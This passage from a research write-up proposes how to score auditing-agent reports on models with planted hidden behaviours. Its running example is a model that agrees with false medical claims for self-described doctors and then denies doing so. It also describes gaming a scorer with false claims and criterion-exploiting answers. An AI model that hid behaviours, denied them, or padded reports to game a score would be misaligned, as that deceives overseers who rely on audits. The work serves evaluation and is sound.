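| R-Judge (Yuan and colleagues) | The whole analysis | Nobody | None needed | Score for identifying the risk | Invented risks in safe records | Splitting and pairing errors |
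| Model differences (Kempf and colleagues) | A hypothesis about two models | The method that generates hypotheses | None needed | Frequency and accuracy on new responses | Missed differences, repeated hypotheses | Incomplete reference lists |
| Activation explanations (Lek and colleagues) | An atomic claim about the source text | The judge | None needed | Assertion risk, token coverage, separate usefulness scores | Finer splitting, wordy claims | Mixing usefulness with precision |
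| Activation explanations (Dingeto) | A specific claim that a model selects | A language model | None needed | Share of claims that affect reconstruction | Repeated facts, edits that change too much | Credit for claims the reconstruction ignores |
| HealthBench (as Dhole and Agichtein describe it) | None; the judge reads the whole answer | Physicians split the reference | Not stated; each criterion has its own check | Points earned / positive points available | Unforeseen errors, long answers, serious omissions offset by minor points | Gains from repetition |
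| PEDANTIC (Knappich and colleagues) | A reason for rejection | The tested model; another model splits the examiner's letter | Best match in each direction, with sharing | Graded and thresholded precision, recall and F1 | Repetition, incomplete letters, unclear treatment of empty lists | Penalties for splitting reasons differently from the examiner |

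## Requirements for a robust score and a scoring procedure

Scoring an audit report is much like scoring a coreference program. Atomic claims resemble mentions, and a compound finding, such as the medical behaviour in the audit example, resembles an entity. But the two problems differ in ways that mean we can't use a coreference formula unchanged.

### Where the coreference analogy breaks down

A coreference program and the human annotators mark up the same text, so a scorer can determine with certainty whether two mentions are the same by comparing their positions. But a fallible judge has to decide whether two claims are the same. In Chen and colleagues' framework, CEAF is a nested matching of mentions within entities, and other similarity measures can replace exact identity, so a judge's verdict could be used there. Every count at the outer level would then include the judge's errors.

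B-cubed, CEAF and LEA require matched claims to be the same claim and each overlap to have a single size. Even a judge that never made mistakes wouldn't produce matches that meet these requirements. If the auditor adds that the model agrees when a user gives a wrong diagnosis, this claim matches r1 for the same reason as p2, the claim about wrong dosages. Treating matched claims as the same would make the dosage and diagnosis claims the same as each other, but neither implies the other. Also, once a splitter has divided p3, the report has four claims about the medical behaviour and the reference list has three, so the overlap is 4 or 3 depending on which side the evaluator counts.

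Findings also have more structure than entities. All mentions of Anna are related in the same way, because they refer to the same person, but in the medical finding r1 describes the behaviour, r2 its trigger and r3 the model's denial of it. The connection between two claims can be false even when both are true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. A coreference metric would miss this error because it checks only whether two items are in the same group.

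Finally, annotators can mark every mention in a text, and each mention normally belongs to one entity. An audit's reference list, however, may omit real behaviours, and a single claim may belong to more than one finding. For example, if the model also denied promoting the brand, a claim about denial would belong to both findings.

One lesson from coreference that doesn't depend on exact identity is to test a metric on useless outputs. Moosavi and Strube took the mentions that a program had found and put each in its own entity, which scored 26.20 under B-cubed and 0 under LEA. Putting them all in one entity, which MUC rewards, scored only 4.43 under LEA. The equivalents for an audit are a report of disconnected fragments and a report that attributes every symptom to one cause.

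The warning against pairing whole groups one-to-one also applies here. If the auditor groups p1 and p2 as one behaviour and treats p3 as another, only one of the two behaviours can be matched to the medical finding. The best match is p3, which covers r2 and r3, so recall is 2/4 even though the report covers three of the four reference claims. As before, the scorer should also choose the weight of each group openly and score finding the pieces separately from joining them.

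### Five requirements

Moosavi and Strube, following Luo, ask two things of a metric. A high score should mean that most of the output is right, and the metric should distinguish good decisions from bad ones. For claims, this suggests five more specific requirements:

1. Adding a false claim never raises the score.
2. Repeating a claim, in the same words or others, changes nothing.
3. Splitting or merging claims without changing their content changes nothing.
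4. Joining findings wrongly costs something.
5. A complete and correct answer scores 1, and an empty answer scores 0.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) proposes a more general principle, information monotonicity, which says that a change that removes relevant information, or adds none, should not raise the expected score. This covers the first requirement and half of the second, but it would still allow a score to fall when an auditor repeats a finding in a summary, which the second requirement rules out.

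The fifth requirement doesn't apply to control models with no planted behaviour, which need a separate rate of false reports.

The table tests the four pairing rules on variations of the audit example, assuming the judge accepts the pairs it should. The last three rows describe new reports that cover the whole reference list. In the last row, the auditor wrongly says that claiming to be a doctor triggers the brand promotion. The splitter reduces this to the fragment "when the user claims to be a doctor", which the judge matches to r2.

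| Report | Unrestricted | Many-to-one | One-to-many | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p1 to p4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Original plus a false claim | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Original plus a copy of p1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Original with p3 split in two | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correct, with r2 and r3 in one claim | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Correct, with r4 spread over two claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
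| Complete, with the trigger attached to the wrong behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(All figures are F1.)

Every rule meets the first requirement here and fails the next three. Adding a copy of p1 raises the score under unrestricted and many-to-one pairing, and lowers it under the other two rules by as much as a false accusation does. Splitting p3 raises the score under every rule, though only slightly under unrestricted pairing. Only unrestricted pairing gives both correct reports a score of 1.

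None of the rules detects the misplaced trigger. A splitter could expose it by keeping the context and writing "the model promotes one brand when the user claims to be a doctor", which doesn't match r2. But that claim is compound again, so a strict judge would also deny credit for the brand promotion, which the auditor got right. Removing the context hides wrong joins, so the procedure needs a separate check of whether the parts of a claim are joined correctly.

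### When a false claim still pays

Passing the first requirement depends on the judge as well as the pairing rule. Suppose a one-to-one pairing has *M* pairs, so F1 is 2*M* / (*n* + *m*), and the auditor adds a claim that has probability *π* of gaining a partner. Expected F1 becomes

2(*M* + *π*) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever *π* is greater than *M* / (*n* + *m*), which is half the current F1. For the original report, with an F1 of 0.50, the threshold is 25%. Small error rates can accumulate over a long reference list until a judge wrongly credits a third of all false claims. An auditor that has found little would then gain, on average, by adding claims it knows to be false.

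The same threshold applies to honest guesses when the judge is perfect. F1 rewards the auditor for including any suspicion with more than a 25% chance of matching an unclaimed entry, even though most of them may be wrong. If false accusations are harmful, the evaluator should report their number alongside F1.

A score can meet the requirements and still not be useful. A score that gives 1 to complete and correct reports and 0 to all others would meet the first three and the fifth, and it would also penalise a wrong join in an otherwise perfect report. But it couldn't distinguish an auditor who missed one detail from one who found nothing, so Moosavi and Strube's second demand still matters.

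### The procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, mostly on other tasks, but the combination is untested.

1. Before reading any answers, write atomic reference claims, group them into findings and give each finding a weight.
2. Split every answer with the rule used for the reference list.
3. Label each answer claim as listed, true but unlisted, false or unresolved. Then merge duplicates that have the same label.
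4. Compute recall from the share of each finding's atomic claims that the answer covers.
5. Compute precision over the distinct claims, leaving out those that are true but unlisted.
6. Check separately whether the answer joined its claims into findings correctly.
7. Report the one-to-one and unrestricted scores as a range.
8. Repeat the scoring with another splitter and another judge, and report whether the ranking of auditors holds.

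### Fixing the reference list

Evaluators who set the weights after reading the answers can unintentionally favour one auditor. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having a language model convert the scoring criteria into a fixed graph before it sees any answers. A judge then assesses each criterion, and the graph's fixed rules combine the verdicts. These rules include gates, which can block or cap credit when a condition fails. For example, a gate could withhold credit for r2 and r3 from a report that doesn't cover r1.

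Across four datasets, their method exactly matched reference ratings on a five-point scale 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than a standard scoring prompt with the same judge model. It also beat a plain weighted combination of criteria on all four, but it had the highest rank correlation with the ratings on only one. An evaluation that compares auditors depends on their order, and the method did not consistently rank best, so the best reason to fix the rules in advance is that others can inspect and rerun them.

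The list of reference claims also needs checking. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has three judge models vote on whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, is consistent, can be assessed from the material supplied, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope. These checks were designed for general criteria such as helpfulness, but all five make sense for reference claims.

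An incomplete list of claims can reduce accuracy more than a poor choice of judge. When Zhang cut each ASQA reference short, usually after its first sentence, accuracy fell by 20 to 24 points, both for judges that split the answer and for holistic ones. The two designs differed by only 10 to 14 points on the same rows. Some loss was inevitable because the labels assumed the full reference, but an audit whose list omits part of a finding has the same problem.

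### Splitting and merging

Splitting both texts by the same rule should reduce mismatches in granularity, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. The choice of rule still greatly affects the number of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on the same texts and got between 7,475 and 29,036 claims. Most of this nearly fourfold difference comes from how many sentences a splitter treats as containing a claim. The splitter with the fewest claims found at least one claim in 40% of sentences and averaged 2.9 claims in each of those. The splitter with the most found at least one in 97% and averaged 4.6.

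A splitter can also lose the connection between two claims. Huang's completeness measure recombines the pieces and estimates the probability that they support the original claim. A dropped "because" should lower this probability, so the measure could flag answers that need splitting again.

Before merging, the evaluator must choose between a strict definition of a duplicate, which keeps p1 and p2 separate, and a looser one, which merges them. Core uses a looser definition. Its tests covered padding but not agreement with human ratings.

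Labelling has to come before merging. Suppose the model accepts wrong diagnoses but corrects wrong dosages, so claim p1 is true and p2 is false. Merging p2 into p1 before labelling them would hide the error. Merging claims only when they have the same label keeps p2 in the count as a false claim.

### Recall and precision

Each finding contributes to recall according to its weight:

recall = Σ weight × (covered atomic claims / atomic claims in the finding) / Σ weight

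This borrows LEA's structure, but a group's weight here doesn't depend on its size, so splitting r3 into ten parts doesn't make the medical finding more important.

Splitting a claim can still distort the score within a finding. If the auditor had missed r3, splitting it into ten claims would lower coverage of the medical finding from 2/3 to 2/12. An evaluator can limit this by checking that the claims in each finding are of similar importance before finalizing the list.

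For precision, the evaluator counts distinct claims:

precision = listed claims / (listed claims + false claims)

The evaluator leaves true but unlisted claims out of both counts and reports them separately. Auditors are therefore not penalized for real discoveries or rewarded for trivial truths such as "the model answers questions." The drawback is that they aren't penalized for trivial truths either, even though somebody has to check them. Publishing the number of trivial truths would at least show how often auditors include them.

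Some claims will remain unresolved because testing them takes too many resources. Counting them as false gives a lower limit for precision, and leaving them out gives an upper limit. If nobody had tested p4, the accusation about errors in code, the precision of the example report would be between 0.75 and 1.00.

Kumar's judge applied similar labels fairly reliably in code review, where it could read the code. But in an audit, checking whether an unlisted claim about the model is true or false requires new conversations with the model, which is probably the most resource-intensive step in the procedure.

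### Checking the joins

Each finding has a base claim, such as r1, and may have qualifiers, such as r2 and r3. A join attaches a qualifier to a base. The evaluator lists the joins in the reference and in the answer, considering only claims that match, and reports

join precision = correct joins / joins in the answer

join recall = correct joins / joins in the reference

The reference list in the audit example has two joins, r2 to r1 and r3 to r1. In p3, the auditor states that the model "does this" for doctors and denies it. Here "this" means agreeing with false medical statements, so both joins are correct. If the auditor had attached the trigger to the brand promotion instead, join precision and join recall would both fall to 1/2. If the auditor had attached both qualifiers to both behaviours, the report would have four joins, two of them correct, giving a precision of 1/2 and a recall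 of 1. A report of disconnected fragments would have a join recall of 0.

This check is untested, but Chiang and Lee tested a related one. They asked language models to write biographies of people with ambiguous names from Wikipedia passages, which often described several people with the same name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% because each fact is true of a Dick Hanley.

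Their version first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the best-matching person on Wikipedia and checks the whole group against that person's page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways, and a language model pipeline scored the same biographies:

| Model | Facts checked separately, human | Facts checked in groups, human | Facts checked separately, automatic | Facts checked in groups, automatic |
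|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

Human annotators score Llama above Tulu when they check facts separately and below it when they check them in groups. Llama was better at copying from the passages, but Tulu did better at distinguishing between people. The automatic pipeline ranks the models correctly on grouped facts, but Llama's score drops by only 9 points, compared with 16 under human annotation. An automatic join check may therefore miss many of the errors it is meant to catch.

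Chiang and Lee leave false causal connections to future work. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested something similar in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, telling the same events in a different order so that true statements implied a false chain of causes. They measured how often a method scored the original above the misleading version; chance would give 50%.

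FActScore, which checks each fact separately, reached 50.45%. Zheng and colleagues' method, which also splits the text into facts but multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order, reached 65.25%. Checking the relations between claims clearly helps, although the result is still poor and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is an old model.

### Ranges and repeats

By definition, one-to-one F1 is the lowest of the four scores for a given match matrix and unrestricted F1 is the highest, so reporting both shows how much the score depends on claims sharing partners. A wide range suggests that the two texts still differ in granularity or that the answer still contains duplicates. The width of the range for real audit reports is unknown.

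Repeating the scoring with a different claim splitter or judge shows whether a result depends on those tools. Wanner and colleagues found that a new splitter can reverse the order of systems with close scores, so checking the ranking is as important as checking the scores. Two judges that agree may still share a weakness. When Roy and colleagues compared six ways of generating scoring criteria, the criteria on which judges agreed most weren't the hardest to exploit.

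One study measured exploitation by having a model write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model, which didn't see the scores, confirmed the violations. Editing the criteria cut the rate of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and left agreement between judges almost unchanged (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.531 before and 0.519 after). Evaluators of audits could run a similar attack by asking a model that has never seen the audited model to write a report that scores well.

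### The audit example scored

Splitting p3 gives the report five claims: p1, p2, the trigger, the denial and p4. Suppose first that p2 merges into p1 and that p4 is false. Three of the four distinct claims are then on the list, so precision is 0.75. The report covers three of the four reference claims, so recall is also 0.75 if every atomic claim has the same weight. If the medical finding and the brand promotion have the same weight instead, recall is 0.50, because the auditor described one finding completely and missed the other.

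If p2 counts as a separate true detail that matches r1, four of the five claims are on the list, so precision is 0.80. The table gives all four combinations.

| Treatment of p2 | Equal weight for | Precision | Recall | F1, unrestricted | F1, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into p1 | Each atomic claim | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Merged into p1 | Each finding | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
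| Separate detail | Each atomic claim | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Separate detail | Each finding | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

(Precision is for unrestricted pairing.)

After p2 is merged, each remaining claim has at most one possible match, so the pairing rule no longer affects the score. The score originally ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 but now has a single value for each choice of weights. Adding a copy of p1 or recombining the two halves of p3 no longer changes it, and adding another false claim lowers F1 from 0.75 to 0.67.

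The weights matter more than anything else in the table. The second auditor from the discussion of pairing rules made three claims, of which one matches r1, one matches r4 and one is false. Precision is 2/3. With equal weight for each atomic claim, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57, below the first auditor's 0.75. With equal weight for each finding, recall is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 and F1 is 0.67, above the first auditor's 0.60. The ranking now depends on the weights, which the procedure requires evaluators to choose before anyone reads the reports, and no longer depends on the pairing rule.

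The third requirement still fails when the splitting rule changes. A finer rule might divide p4 into "the model's code contains errors" and "the model puts them there on purpose". If both are false, precision falls from 3/4 to 3/5. Using the same rule for every auditor makes their scores comparable, but precision still depends on the rule, which is one reason to repeat the scoring with a second splitter.

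### Testing the procedure

The requirements specify which way a score should move, so an evaluator can test them without human ratings. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) takes this approach for metrics that estimate how new a paper's ideas are. It proposes adding copies or paraphrases of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a paper's atomic claims to the pool of earlier papers. The novelty score should fall with each increase, and fall further when a single earlier paper contains all the claims.

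For audits, the evaluator could repeat a growing share of a report's claims, first word for word and then as paraphrases, and check that the score stays the same. The evaluator could also use claims from reports on other models as false claims, after checking that they aren't true of the audited model. Swapping the triggers of two findings would test the join check. Judges make random errors, so each test should compare average scores across many reports.

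### Costs and the case for a holistic judge

Matching an answer's 30 claims against a list of 20 requires judging 600 pairs, and checking the answer's claims for duplicates adds 435 more. Using two splitters and two judges raises the total to more than 4,000 decisions per report, not counting any investigation of unlisted claims. Giving the judge one answer claim at a time with a whole list would reduce this to about 240 calls, but GPT-4o became less accurate when it had to give many verdicts in one call.

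A holistic judge needs one call and sometimes does as well or better. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.23% when it rated how consistent the whole text was with its source, far better than when it checked separate facts and one point behind the version with the order check. On the most subtle distortions, the holistic rating was slightly ahead, at 58.57% to 57.87%. Splitting a text removes the relations between its claims, and the order check mostly restored information that the holistic judge already had.

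Holistic judging also avoids the third requirement's arithmetic problem, because it doesn't count claims. It may be a little more sensitive to style. When Zhang added a sentence of filler to 50 ASQA answers, GPT-4.1 changed five of its holistic verdicts and three of the verdicts it reached by splitting the answer. Opus-4.6 changed two holistic verdicts and one reached by splitting. These differences are too small to be strong evidence.

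Zhang recommends reporting a holistic baseline before doing the extra work of splitting texts, and audits should do the same. That baseline is probably enough for a model with one planted behaviour. With several findings, it doesn't show which ones the auditor missed. The judge also weights the findings without stating how, and those weights would decide which of the two auditors wins the comparison.

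An evaluator could score a sample of reports both ways and, if the rankings agree, use the holistic judge for the rest. If they disagree, the evaluator can look for the reason in the claim labels and join scores.
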